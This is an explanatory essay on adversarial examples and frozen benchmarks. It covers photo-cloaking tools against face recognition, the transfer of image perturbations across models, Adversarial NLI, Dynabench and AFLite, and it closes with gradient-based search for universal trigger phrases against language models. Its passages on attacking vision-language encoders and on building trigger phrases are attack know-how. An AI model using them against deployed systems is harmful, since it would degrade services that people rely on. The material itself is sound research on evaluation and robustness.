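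Such a system typically uses a feature extractor, a network g that turns each face into a list of numbers so that pictures of the same person lie close together. To identify a new picture x, the system finds the stored picture x′ with the smallest distance ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ and returns that picture's name. Suppose the extractor gave only one number per face, about 1 for Anna and about 3 for Ben. Anna alters her online photographs so that the extractor places them at 6. The extractor places a new, unaltered picture of her at 1.2, which is 4.8 from her stored photographs and 1.8 from Ben's, so the system returns "Ben". If a later extractor places the same altered photographs at 1.3, the system returns "Anna".

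This procedure does not retrain the extractor on the altered photographs. The protection works only if the extractor maps them to the wrong place, so each one is an ordinary adversarial example against the extractor. The results are therefore relevant to frozen tests.

The scoring is different, though, because one well-placed photograph of Anna is enough for the system to recognise her. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues left ten of a user's photographs unaltered, about a tenth of the total, the error rate fell below 20% for both tools. A new extractor can therefore defeat the protection even if it misplaces most of the altered photographs, so the error rates below may understate how many individual images still work.

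The experiments used FaceScrub, a dataset of more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. One celebrity at a time played the user. The stored collection contained 70% of that person's pictures, altered by the tool at its strongest setting, and unaltered pictures of the other 529 people. The user's remaining pictures were left unaltered for testing, and the error rate is the share of them that the system attributed to somebody else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues repeated this with 20 celebrities and averaged the results.

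### Error rates on seven extractors

The table lists the extractors by the date when everything needed to reproduce them became public. Its figures come from the study and from *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a later commentary on the study in ICLR Blogposts. Where the table has a word instead of a number, the word summarises a result from the study's charts. The original Fawkes (version 0.3) uses WebFace as its source model, version 1.0 uses Celeb1M, and LowKey uses several extractors at once.

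| Extractor | Fawkes 0.3 | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | ineffective | effective | effective |
| WebFace | 55% | 73% | 77% |
| VGG-Face | ineffective | effective | effective |
| Celeb1M | 5% or less | 100% | effective |
| ArcFace | ineffective | effective | effective |
| MagFace | 5% or less | 5% | effective |
| CLIP, adapted to faces | ineffective | ineffective | 16% |

The system with WebFace misidentified people about 8% of the time when they had not altered their photographs, so an error rate of 5% means no protection.

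The original Fawkes worked only on its own source model. MagFace appeared in March 2021, eight months after Fawkes, and a company that switched to it could have recognised people from photographs they had altered in 2020. Release dates explain less than the study suggests when it presents this as a matter of waiting for better models. Fawkes 1.0 came out in April 2021, a month after MagFace, and failed against it from the start. LowKey came out two months before MagFace and still worked against it. In the study's public code, ftramer's *FaceCure*, LowKey caused errors on every test picture of one celebrity when the system used MagFace. LowKey did badly against CLIP, which OpenAI published in the same month.

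Similarity between the models explains more. MagFace has the same architecture and training data as LowKey's source extractors, whereas CLIP was trained on images paired with text. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because Fawkes 1.0's source model was also trained on MagFace's data and has the same type of architecture. LowKey's use of several source models may explain the difference, although the two tools also differ in other ways.

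The CLIP result needs some care, since nobody had built a face-recognition system on CLIP and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had to make their own. Unmodified CLIP got 17% of FaceScrub pictures wrong without any attack and 29% wrong under LowKey. They then trained it further on two standard face collections, which raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to the altered photographs. The version in the table averages the two sets of weights:

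$$\theta = 0.6\,\theta_{\text{tuned}} + 0.4\,\theta_{\text{CLIP}}$$

LowKey doubled this model's error rate from 8% to 16%, but the model still recognised the user in about five pictures out of six. The middle step matters most for frozen tests, because ordinary training on faces, with no adversarial purpose, made old instances effective again. A model that passes a frozen set can therefore start failing it after a routine update.

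Improving the tool does not protect photographs that are already online. When half of a user's pictures carried alterations from Fawkes 0.3 and half from 1.0, the error rate was only 6% even on the extractor that 1.0 targets, because the older half still made the user identifiable. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*, Fawkes's developers reported signs in early 2021 that Microsoft had trained its Azure face service against Fawkes, and they patched the program.

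Anyone who can run the tool can easily do that kind of training. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered pictures of 265 people with Fawkes and LowKey, and trained an extractor to recognise each person with and without the alterations. Its error rate on other people's altered photographs fell to between 5% and 8%, about the same as for unprotected users. They also trained a classifier that detected altered pictures with over 99% accuracy. A classifier trained only on Fawkes pictures detected LowKey pictures just as well, but one trained only on LowKey pictures detected Fawkes pictures with 72% accuracy. A developer who knows how an evaluator makes test instances can therefore prepare for the whole set without seeing any of it.

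### Perturbations from 2015 on classifiers up to 2020

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran a second experiment, closer to an ordinary frozen test. They used PGD to alter ImageNet photographs against four classifiers available in 2015 (GoogLeNet, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50), allowing each pixel value to change by up to 16/255, four times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet. The alterations cut the four models' combined top-5 accuracy from 93% to 0%. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images with the right label among the five best guesses, while top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess. They then tested the same images on 14 classifiers published between December 2015 and October 2020.

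| Classifier | Published | Top-1, original | Top-1, altered | Top-5, original | Top-5, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Dec 2015 | 76% | 8% | 93% | 36% |
| Wide-ResNet-101 | May 2016 | 78% | 14% | 95% | 43% |
| DenseNet-121 | Aug 2016 | 77% | 11% | 94% | 39% |
| ResNeXt-101 | Nov 2016 | 79% | 15% | 95% | 44% |
| Dual Path Network-107 | Jul 2017 | 80% | 25% | 95% | 58% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | Sep 2017 | 80% | 23% | 95% | 54% |
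| IG-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 38% | 97% | 70% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% | 98% | 79% |
| SK-ResNeXt-50 | Mar 2019 | 79% | 29% | 94% | 61% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% | 97% | 61% |
| SWSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 44% | 96% | 76% |
| ECA-ResNet-101 | Oct 2019 | 81% | 34% | 96% | 66% |
| ResNeSt-101 | Apr 2020 | 79% | 38% | 96% | 70% |
| ViT-16 | Oct 2020 | 83% | 57% | 97% | 86% |

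The old alterations became less effective over the five years, but the newest classifier still lost 26 points of top-1 accuracy to images made against models five years older. The study's description of the alterations as near-ineffective is therefore too strong. The decline was uneven. The best classifier of 2018 scored 49% on the altered images, and no model in the table beat it until late 2020. The two networks from May 2019 have the same architecture and the same accuracy on original images, but their developers trained them differently, and one scored 26% on the altered images while the other scored 44%.

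These figures don't show how the newer classifiers would fare against perturbations optimised for them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues remark that CLIP remains vulnerable to new perturbations, but they did not test this, and CLIP is not among the 14 classifiers. The AutoAttack results on CLIP support the remark, as does *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, by Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues. They optimised new perturbations against CLIP, with a root-mean-square size of about 1% of the pixel range, and reduced its top-1 accuracy on an ImageNet test set from 55.95% to 0.03%.

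### Why an image made for one model fools another

The effect of an old alteration on a new model depends, to a first approximation, on how well the two models' gradients agree. Let g_S be the gradient of the source model's loss at an image and g_T the gradient of the target model's loss. A single gradient-sign step on the source changes each pixel by ε in the direction of g_S's sign, and the target's loss then rises by about

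$$\epsilon \sum_i g_{T,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{S,i})$$

A step made for the target itself would raise the loss by ε Σ|g_{T,i}|. The ratio of the first quantity to this one lies between −1 and 1. For the three updates in the earlier linear example, the ratio is 1, −1 and 1/3, and only the first updated model still fails on the old instance.

An old alteration can transfer even if it affects the later model much less than a fresh attack would. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and a fresh attack can push an undefended model far past the point of error. If it pushes ten times further than necessary, an old alteration with a tenth of its effect is enough. This also suggests why larger alterations transfer better, though the approximation becomes less accurate as the alteration grows.

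Models have similar gradients when they rely on the same features of an image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggested in their 2014 paper that models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so an alteration that works against one set of weights tends to work against another. If two classifiers recognise cats partly by the fine texture of their fur, adding a trace of that texture to a picture of a dog may mislead both. The CLIP experiment fits this account. CLIP resisted LowKey until training on the usual face collections presumably taught it some of the features that other face extractors use. Its architecture and training objective didn't change.

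Optimising on several source models at once favours those common features. Suppose each source model's gradient is the sum of a part c that all of them share and a part r that is specific to the model. The average over K models is

$$\bar g = c + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

If the specific parts are unrelated and of similar size, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. With four models, the average is half as large, while c is unchanged. But c is only what these particular models share. The four classifiers from 2015 are all convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. ViT, the most resistant classifier in the table, is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and compares them with one another. Architecture is only part of the explanation, since scores among the convolutional networks range from 8% to 49%.

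Searching more thoroughly for alterations that fool one model can make them less effective on others. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found, in experiments on Inception networks, that alterations made in many small steps transferred somewhat less well than those made in one. A likely reason is that the first step mostly follows broad features that other models share, while later steps exploit details of the source model. The many-step search was much stronger on the source model, causing errors on more than 99% of images when it aimed for the class the model ranked least likely, against 63% to 69% for the ordinary single step. Optimising a test to be as hard as possible for the current model may therefore make it go out of date sooner.

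The finding does not always hold. The ImageNet alterations from 2015 came from an iterated search and still left ResNet-101, a deeper relative of one of the source models, with 8% accuracy. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) proposes correcting for what it calls the bias of the "surrogate", meaning the source model.

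Single-step alterations are also a poor lasting test because, as in the AutoAttack comparison earlier, a network trained on them can resist them and still fail under a stronger attack. Kurakin and colleagues' retrained network got 73.9% right under a single-step attack with changes of up to 16/255, but 1.5% under the iterated one. When training used steps computed from the correct label, networks even scored higher on altered images than on clean ones, an effect Kurakin and colleagues call *label leaking*. The alteration depends on the correct label so simply that the network can learn to infer the label from the alteration. They recommend computing the step from the model's own most likely answer instead.

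### Foundation models with a shared encoder, and without one

Recent results on transfer between vision foundation models look contradictory, and Pulfer and colleagues' study, published in 2025, contains both kinds. Many applications use the same public network (an encoder) to turn images into features, and add a small component of their own for classification, captioning or some other task. The study therefore attacks the encoder f directly. It subtracts the average features μ of a set of training images, then uses 50 steps of PGD to find a permitted image x′ that minimises

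$$\cos\big(f(x')-\mu,\; f(x)-\mu\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point the same way and falls as they diverge. The search doesn't require the correct label or any knowledge of the task.

Pulfer and colleagues made such images on each of 18 encoders and tested them on the others. The encoders were trained by seven methods and had from 21 million to more than a billion parameters. The images rarely transferred, and there was no clear pattern in when they did. Transfer was more likely between encoders of different sizes trained by the same method, but even there it was inconsistent. Each image was made with a single source model and a plain iterated search, so images from a search designed for transfer might transfer more often.

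Images optimised against the encoder inside a larger system worked far more reliably. PaliGemma, a vision-language model, uses an encoder called SigLIP to turn images into features for a language model. Pulfer and colleagues attacked SigLIP without ever running the language model. With changes of about 1% of the pixel range, PaliGemma's accuracy on open-ended questions about images fell from 76.9% to 41.6%, and its score on CIDEr, a measure of how well captions match those written by people, fell from 131.4 to 16.4. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) also attacks only the vision encoder and reports strong effects on several models, using much less memory and time. It leaves transfer between different vision-language architectures to future work. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) aims to improve transfer from encoders to large vision-language models.

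In the successful cases, the source model was a component of the target, so the attack had to work against the same weights again. The 18 encoders share no weights, so an alteration transfers only if separately trained networks happen to be sensitive to it.

Fine-tuning lies between these two cases. Pulfer and colleagues adapted three encoders to ImageNet, both with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights alone, and with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. They then tested the adapted models on images made against the original encoders. Accuracy was between 5.0% and 15.6% after LoRA, hardly better than the 0.2% to 9.9% of the unadapted encoders, but between 75.7% and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. A developer who releases a fully fine-tuned model could therefore report a large gain on the frozen set. The researchers made no new images against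 the fine-tuned models, however, so the gain doesn't show that these models are harder to fool.

If an update to a vision-language model replaces only the language part, the old image failures will probably remain, but a new image encoder may remove most of them.

Changes outside the network can also affect test results. Pulfer and colleagues note that resizing or flipping an image weakens their attack, so a new version with the same weights could pass an old test just by resizing its inputs differently. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues gave Fawkes and LowKey an easier task, since every face in their experiments was already cropped, aligned and of fixed size. *Unlearnable Faces* (Oh, Park and Lee, 2026) proposes a form of photo protection meant to survive the extraction of faces from pictures, though it would still have to work on extractors that do not yet exist.

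## Adversarial NLI: questions written to defeat the current language model

Unlike an altered photograph, a sentence written to mislead a language model has no original to take a label from, so people have to label it and check the label. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built a large test this way in *Adversarial NLI*, paying people to write statements that a running model would misjudge.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a short passage and a statement, called the hypothesis, and decides whether the passage makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For example, one passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, and the hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The right answer is contradiction, but the model answered entailment. Another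 passage reports that a motorcyclist hit a lamppost, and the hypothesis is that the lamppost was stationary. People choose entailment because lampposts don't normally move, but the model answered neutral.

Older collections of such items had become too easy, partly because their wording gave answers away. RoBERTa, one of the best language models of 2019, got 92.6% right on SNLI, a standard collection. A version given the hypotheses without the passages still got 71.8%, while guessing would get about a third right.

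### Writers, a live model and verifiers

The writers were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each received a passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis that should have that label. The source model immediately predicted a label, and the writer saw the probability it assigned to each option. If the prediction was wrong, the writer explained what might have caused the error. If it was right, the writer tried again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The writer therefore searches for inputs the model gets wrong, as PGD does with images, but uses the model's probabilities instead of a gradient.

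Two other workers then labelled each item that had misled the model. If both agreed with the writer, the item counted as a verified failure. If only one did, a third worker decided. If two verifiers agreed on a different label, they overruled the writer, and the item went into the training data only. Nie and colleagues discarded items on which nobody could agree. The test sets contain only verified failures, in nearly equal numbers for each label, so guessing scores about 33%.

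After each round, Nie and colleagues added the new items to the training data, trained a stronger source model and started again with new passages. The first source model was BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and another standard dataset, MNLI. For the later rounds, they trained several copies of the stronger RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The passages came from Wikipedia in rounds 1 and 2, and round 3 added news, fiction, transcripts of trials and debates, and how-to guides.

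| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, also trained on round 2 |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Attempts allowed | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent failures, share of all attempts | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Verified failures, share of all attempts | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Median time per verified failure | 125 s | 189 s | 157 s |

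Each round tests the newest model on new examples written to defeat it. The share of attempts that produced a verified failure more than halved between rounds 1 and 2. It rose slightly in round 3, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell again, to 6.92%. The models became harder to mislead, but the higher limit on attempts may exaggerate the improvement, because a writer stuck on a difficult passage could now add ten unsuccessful attempts to the total instead of five.

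The kinds of failure also changed. An expert tagged 500 items from each round and found that 38% of round 1 items involved numbers, such as working out someone's age from a date, but far fewer round 3 items did. The share that required outside knowledge rose from 53% to 63%. The stronger models may have forced writers to find new ways to defeat them, but the passages had changed too, and Wikipedia articles are full of dates. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later hand-coded all three development sets (the items set aside for tuning models) to show which kinds of inference defeat which models, in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*.

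### The finished rounds as frozen tests

Each round's test items stay fixed once the round is over. The table gives the accuracy of several models on each round and on SNLI. FEVER is a collection of factual claims that Nie and colleagues converted to the same format.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI (source for round 1) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
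| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and round 1 (source for round 2) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 |
| RoBERTa, plus round 2 (source for round 3) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 |
| RoBERTa, plus round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |
| BERT, same data as the row above | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 |
| XLNet, same data | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 |

BERT scored zero on round 1 because of how the items were selected. RoBERTa, trained on the same ordinary data, scored 47.6%. A developer who replaced BERT with RoBERTa and ran only this test would report a gain of almost 48 points, although the two models were 1.3 points apart on SNLI. BERT scores higher than RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3, where the writers were trying to mislead RoBERTa, so the ranking depends on which model the writers targeted.

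The source models for rounds 2 and 3 scored well below chance on the questions written to defeat them, even though each was a group of separately trained copies. Nie and colleagues infer that the writers had found weaknesses common to that class of model rather than quirks of one copy.

Training on the round 2 items improved RoBERTa's performance much more on the fixed round 2 test than against new attacks. Its score on the test rose from 19.3% to 44.3%, which cut its errors by almost a third. When writers attacked the retrained model using new Wikipedia passages, the share of attempts that yielded a verified failure fell from 8.07% to 6.92%, a reduction of about a seventh.

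It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better inference. A version of RoBERTa trained on all the data but shown only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within three points of the version that read the passages. Nie and colleagues conclude that the tests are extremely hard, but the scores also mean that a model could have made most of the gain on those two rounds by learning which wordings tend to go with which label.

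### Scores from GPT-3 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, did barely better than chance on Adversarial NLI even with worked examples in its prompt. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) cited this as evidence that models were still far from human performance on the task.

Later models have done much better. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six open models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The largest was Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. Given a few examples in the prompt, the larger models far outperformed a BERT model trained for the task, but none exceeded 70% on the round 3 development set. On some other inference tests, the best models reached 80% to 90%.

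*The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026), a study of how to choose examples for a prompt, reports the newest scores. On round 3, six open models scored between 45.5 and 61.5 without examples, and the best result with examples was 66.84, for Gemma 3 27B. These scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three labels and averages the results, so they are not directly comparable with accuracy. All six models are small or mid-sized, so their scores are weak evidence of how the leading models of 2026 would perform.

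None of these newer models served as a source model, so comparisons among them avoid the reversal that affects BERT and RoBERTa. Madaan and colleagues found that the test clearly separates larger models from smaller ones. They also looked for signs that the models had seen the items in training, and concluded that such exposure had not raised the scores. That conclusion is weakly supported for Adversarial NLI, because almost every item shares some text with the training data, probably through its passage, and too few items without overlap remain for a reliable comparison.

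More training on ordinary items doesn't seem to help much. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), training on 600,000 extra pairs from MNLI and FEVER raised the system's score by only 0.6 points. Adversarial NLI has therefore stayed hard surprisingly long for a frozen test, but its items cover only what misled BERT and RoBERTa in 2019.

### Dynabench: keeping the search open

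Nie and colleagues wrote that if models mastered the test, researchers could collect another round. Dynabench is a website for doing this continuously. It gives annotators access to current models, shows them which words influenced a model's answer, and has other people check the failures. Kiela and colleagues started it with four tasks: inference, answering questions about a passage, classifying a text's sentiment as positive or negative, and detecting hate speech.

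*Beat the AI* (2020) supplied the first question-answering round. For each of three source models, it kept 12,000 questions, all of which that model had answered wrongly. For inference, Dynabench began a fourth round after the three of Adversarial NLI, using source models with two different architectures. Kiela and colleagues hoped this would stop the items from fitting one architecture too closely.

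Across the four tasks, they report verified failure rates between 33% and 44%, and warn against comparing tasks because the models and interfaces differ. The 33% for inference is hard to reconcile with Nie and colleagues' figures, because the three earlier rounds supply almost all of the 170,294 inference items, and only about 9.5% of the items from those rounds were verified failures. The 33% may describe only the new round.

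The hate-speech project is better evidence that repeated rounds improved a model. Trained analysts wrote the items over four rounds, and in the last three they also made a small edit to about half of the items that reversed the correct label. Later models made fewer errors when analysts wrote new items to defeat them, and were the most accurate on every round's data. The final model also scored 94% on HateCheck, a set of diagnostic tests written by other researchers, which was higher than the scores of the models HateCheck's creators had tested. The HateCheck items were not selected against any of the project's models, so this score does not have the same problem as BERT's zero.

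Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that, with their method, annotators might concentrate on one flaw until developers fix it, while the model might forget what it learned from earlier rounds. They therefore recommend testing each model on all the rounds and on good ordinary tests as well. They also admit that annotators cannot write questions against a future model, and assume that a varied group of today's good models is a reasonable substitute.

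Another problem is cost, which was about $1.00 per checked item for Adversarial NLI, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. Kiela and colleagues expect the cost to rise as models become harder to mislead. Generating questions automatically can replace some of the writers, but the answers still need checking.

### AFLite: removing the easy items

A cheaper way to make a hard test is to start with an existing one and delete whatever the source model finds easy. AFLite, an algorithm for doing this, uses the lists of numbers (representations) that the source model computes for each item. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using only those representations as input, and gives each item i a predictability score:

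$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{\text{number of classifiers that label } i \text{ correctly}}{\text{number of classifiers that label } i}$$

It removes the items with the highest scores above a threshold, trains new classifiers on what is left, and repeats until few items qualify for removal. If the threshold were 0.75, an item that nine out of ten classifiers labelled correctly would be removed, while one that only half labelled correctly would stay. The simple classifiers can't easily predict the surviving items' answers from the source model's representation.

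A test filtered against one model can soon become easy for newer ones. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) reports that SWAG, a commonsense test, misled most models when it appeared in 2018 but was soon easy for BERT. The survey also notes that Contrast Sets, another kind of test, were deliberately built without a model in the process.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how the choice of source model affects the result. They changed AFLite so that its classifiers learned only from training data, then used them to filter separate test items. They filtered four tests (SNLI, MNLI and two tests of commonsense reasoning) with each of 18 source models, and ran all 18 models on every filtered version. The evaluated models were trained separately from the copies used for filtering.

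Filtering with stronger source models left items that were harder for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with a version of DeBERTa, one of the strongest models. The ranking of the models varied with the source model, especially on SNLI and MNLI. On the two commonsense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

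Part of the change in ranking is noise. With the easy items removed from SNLI and MNLI, all 18 models score between about 35% and 45%, so models next to each other in the ranking are on average about 0.6 points apart. On a filtered test of 1,000 items, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is enough to change a model's rank by several places.

The rest is a bias against the source model. When Phang and colleagues filtered a test with one model and evaluated a separately trained copy of it, the copy fell several places in the ranking in almost every case and never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. The penalty is therefore tied to the underlying pretrained model, and retraining that model for the task doesn't remove it.

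An example shows how the selection reorders a ranking. Suppose model A fails 100 items on a 1,000-item test, model B fails 120, and both fail 60 of the same items. Model C fails 150 items. Of these, A also fails 40, B also fails 60, and at least one of the two fails 80.

| Items kept | Number of items | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| A's failures | 100 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
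| B's failures | 120 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Failures of A or B | 160 | 37.5% | 25% | 50% |

If the test keeps only the questions A gets wrong, A ranks last, although it is the best of the three models. Keeping the questions that either A or B gets wrong ranks those two correctly, because the test now includes all their errors. But C, the worst model, ranks first because the test leaves out 70 of its errors. Using several source models makes comparisons among them fairer, but does not make the test fair to a later model.

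Phang and colleagues also tested their models on Adversarial NLI, after training them only on SNLI and MNLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored at about chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. This fits the filtering results, but human writers had written questions to defeat only two of the models tested, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about human-written tests. Kiela and colleagues had been less concerned because scores on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically between models. The reversal between BERT and RoBERTa suggests that even modest differences deserve attention.

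Phang and colleagues' simplest remedy is to test a wide range of models and never judge how hard a test is by the source model's own score. They also suggest filtering with a varied group of source models, or weighting items by how many source models select them. Either would take much more computation, and AFLite would still favour items on which people disagree. SNLI and MNLI record five annotators' labels for each test item and accept a label if at least three agree. The stronger the source model, the less the annotators agreed on the items that survived filtering. For those items, Phang and colleagues would collect more labels and score a model on how well it predicts the spread of human answers.

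### A theory of repeated rounds

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked whether models keep improving if annotators and developers continue this process indefinitely. In their basic setup, they assume that a perfect classifier exists, that developers can always train a model that errs on at most a share ε of the current data, and that annotators can draw at random from all the new model's errors. The next dataset mixes, in equal parts, the original data and the errors of each model so far. The final answer to each item is a majority vote among all the models.

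If training were perfect (ε = 0), no model would repeat an error that annotators had already exposed. No two models would then share an error, so a majority vote among three would always be right.

With imperfect training, three rounds still help a lot. Suppose that the original data represent the cases of interest well. The first model errs on at most ε of them. Its errors make up half of the second collection, so the second model can err on at most 2ε of those errors without exceeding its overall limit of ε. The first two models therefore err together on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all cases. By the same reasoning, the second model errs on at most 2ε of the original data, and the third on at most 3ε of each part of its collection. The third model thus shares at most 3ε² with the first and 6ε² with the second. The vote is wrong only where at least two models err, so

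$$R(\text{vote}) \le 2\epsilon^2 + 3\epsilon^2 + 6\epsilon^2 = 11\epsilon^2$$

With ε at 1%, the vote errs on at most 0.11% of cases.

More rounds bring no further guarantee. Each old set of errors becomes a smaller share of the collection, so a model can meet the developers' error target while getting that set wrong again. After 99 rounds of additions, the collection has 100 equal parts, and a model with an allowed error rate, ε, of 1% could fail on every item in one of them. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the parts and votes, there can be a sequence of models whose vote errs on at least ε²/8 of cases. This is a worst-case result, so a particular project may do better.

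To see whether the limit appears in practice, they simulated the process on CIFAR-10 and SNLI. They trained a classifier and kept only the items it got right, so that a perfect solution existed. They then repeatedly trained new models, giving more weight to items that earlier models had got wrong. In 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero. On CIFAR-10, runs that began badly did not catch up with those that began well. These runs used lightweight models and no human annotators, so they support the claim that progress can stall but don't show when a project like Dynabench would.

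Shirali and colleagues also analysed a hierarchical design, which treats the vote of three models as a single model, collects that vote's errors, and starts another set of three rounds. After three such sets, a vote among the three votes has an error of order ε³. If ε is 1%, the error falls from about one in 10,000 for a single set's vote to about one in a million, before multiplying by constants. Organisers have to run nine rounds, and they can't run the three sets in parallel because annotators working independently might find the same weaknesses. Shirali and colleagues prove that the second layer can't guarantee an error of order ε⁴, which is what squaring the error again would give.

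Real annotators find the errors that occur to them, not a random sample of all the model's errors. This makes the negative result more convincing, since progress can stall even with ideal annotators, but it makes the ε² and ε³ guarantees less useful in practice. Nie and colleagues also retrained a single model after each round instead of taking a vote.

The theory predicts worse results when some labels are wrong. If more than a share ε of the data has random labels, no model can learn those items, so annotators keep finding "errors" among them. Shirali and colleagues prove that such items can come to make up a substantial part of the collection, however rare they were at the start.

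### How wrong labels accumulate among the failures

The same thing happens when an evaluator simply keeps the items that a model fails. Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 yes-or-no items are mislabelled, and a model answers 5% of items wrongly, whether or not their labels are right. The model fails 49 of the 980 correctly labelled items. It answers 19 of the 20 mislabelled items correctly, but these are marked as failures. The model therefore appears to fail 68 items, of which 19 (28%) are mislabelled.

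Now suppose that a successor errs on 1% of items. It fails about 10 of the correctly labelled items, and the test marks it wrong on almost all of the 20 mislabelled ones. It appears to fail on about 30 items, and two thirds of them are mislabelled. In general, if a share δ of the labels is wrong and the model errs at a rate e, the mislabelled share of its apparent failures is

$$\frac{\delta(1-e)}{\delta(1-e) + (1-\delta)e}$$

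Wrong labels account for half of a model's apparent failures when its true error rate equals the share of wrong labels. If an evaluator made a new "hard" test from the successor's 30 failures without checking the labels, a perfect model would score about 33% on it.

Verifiers remove most of the wrong labels, but they have to catch a larger share as models improve. Even if they never rejected a correct label, they would have to catch about 86% of the wrong labels among the first model's failures and 97% among the successor's to keep mislabelled items to 5% of the selected failures.

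Adversarial NLI shows the same pattern. On Wikipedia passages, verifiers rejected 38% of the apparent failures in round 1, 51% in round 2 and 53% in round 3, as the source models became stronger. Some of the rejected items were probably ambiguous rather than simply mislabelled. The checks seem to have worked fairly well, since an expert found only 3% to 4% of the verified items ambiguous or debatable.

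Older tests had less protection against faulty labels. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI items that the largest Llama model had apparently got wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 out of 100 people had chosen the model's answer. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 disagreements between models and annotators and traced a significant portion to the annotators, although most were still the models' mistakes. Correcting for this would raise the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o to 91%, but the study calls that conclusion premature because nobody checked whether the model and annotators were both wrong on items where they agreed. In the yes-or-no example, the first model agrees with a wrong label in only one of its 932 apparent successes, so an evaluator with limited time should check the failures first.

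## Trigger phrases optimised on one language model and tried on others

Each item in Adversarial NLI needed a new idea from a human writer. A computer search can look for a single phrase that makes a model fail on almost any input containing it. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) calls such a phrase a universal trigger. An evaluator can add one to a thousand ordinary questions and get a thousand test instances with little extra work. But these instances all depend on the same few words, so if an update happens to make the model ignore those words, it will pass the whole set at once.

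### Choosing words with a gradient

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient gives a direction in which to move an embedding, but a small step in that direction almost never lands on the embedding of another token, so the search has to replace whole tokens.

Wallace and colleagues, building on an earlier method called HotFlip, use the gradient to estimate what each replacement would do. Let e be the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and L a loss that falls as the model gets closer to the wrong answer the evaluator wants. Then

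$$L(e') \approx L(e) + (e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

Suppose the current token has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient of the loss there is (−2, 1). Replacing it with a token at (3, 1) changes the embedding by (2, 0), so the estimated change in the loss is 2 × (−2) + 0 × 1 = −4. For a token at (1.5, 0), the change is (0.5, −1) and the estimate is −2. The same gradient can be used to rank the whole vocabulary this way, and the ranking takes less computation than running the model once.

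The estimates are rough, especially for distant tokens, so the search then runs the model on the most promising tokens. If the token at (3, 1) lowers the loss by only 0.5 and the one at (1.5, 0) lowers it by 1.5, the search keeps the token at (1.5, 0).

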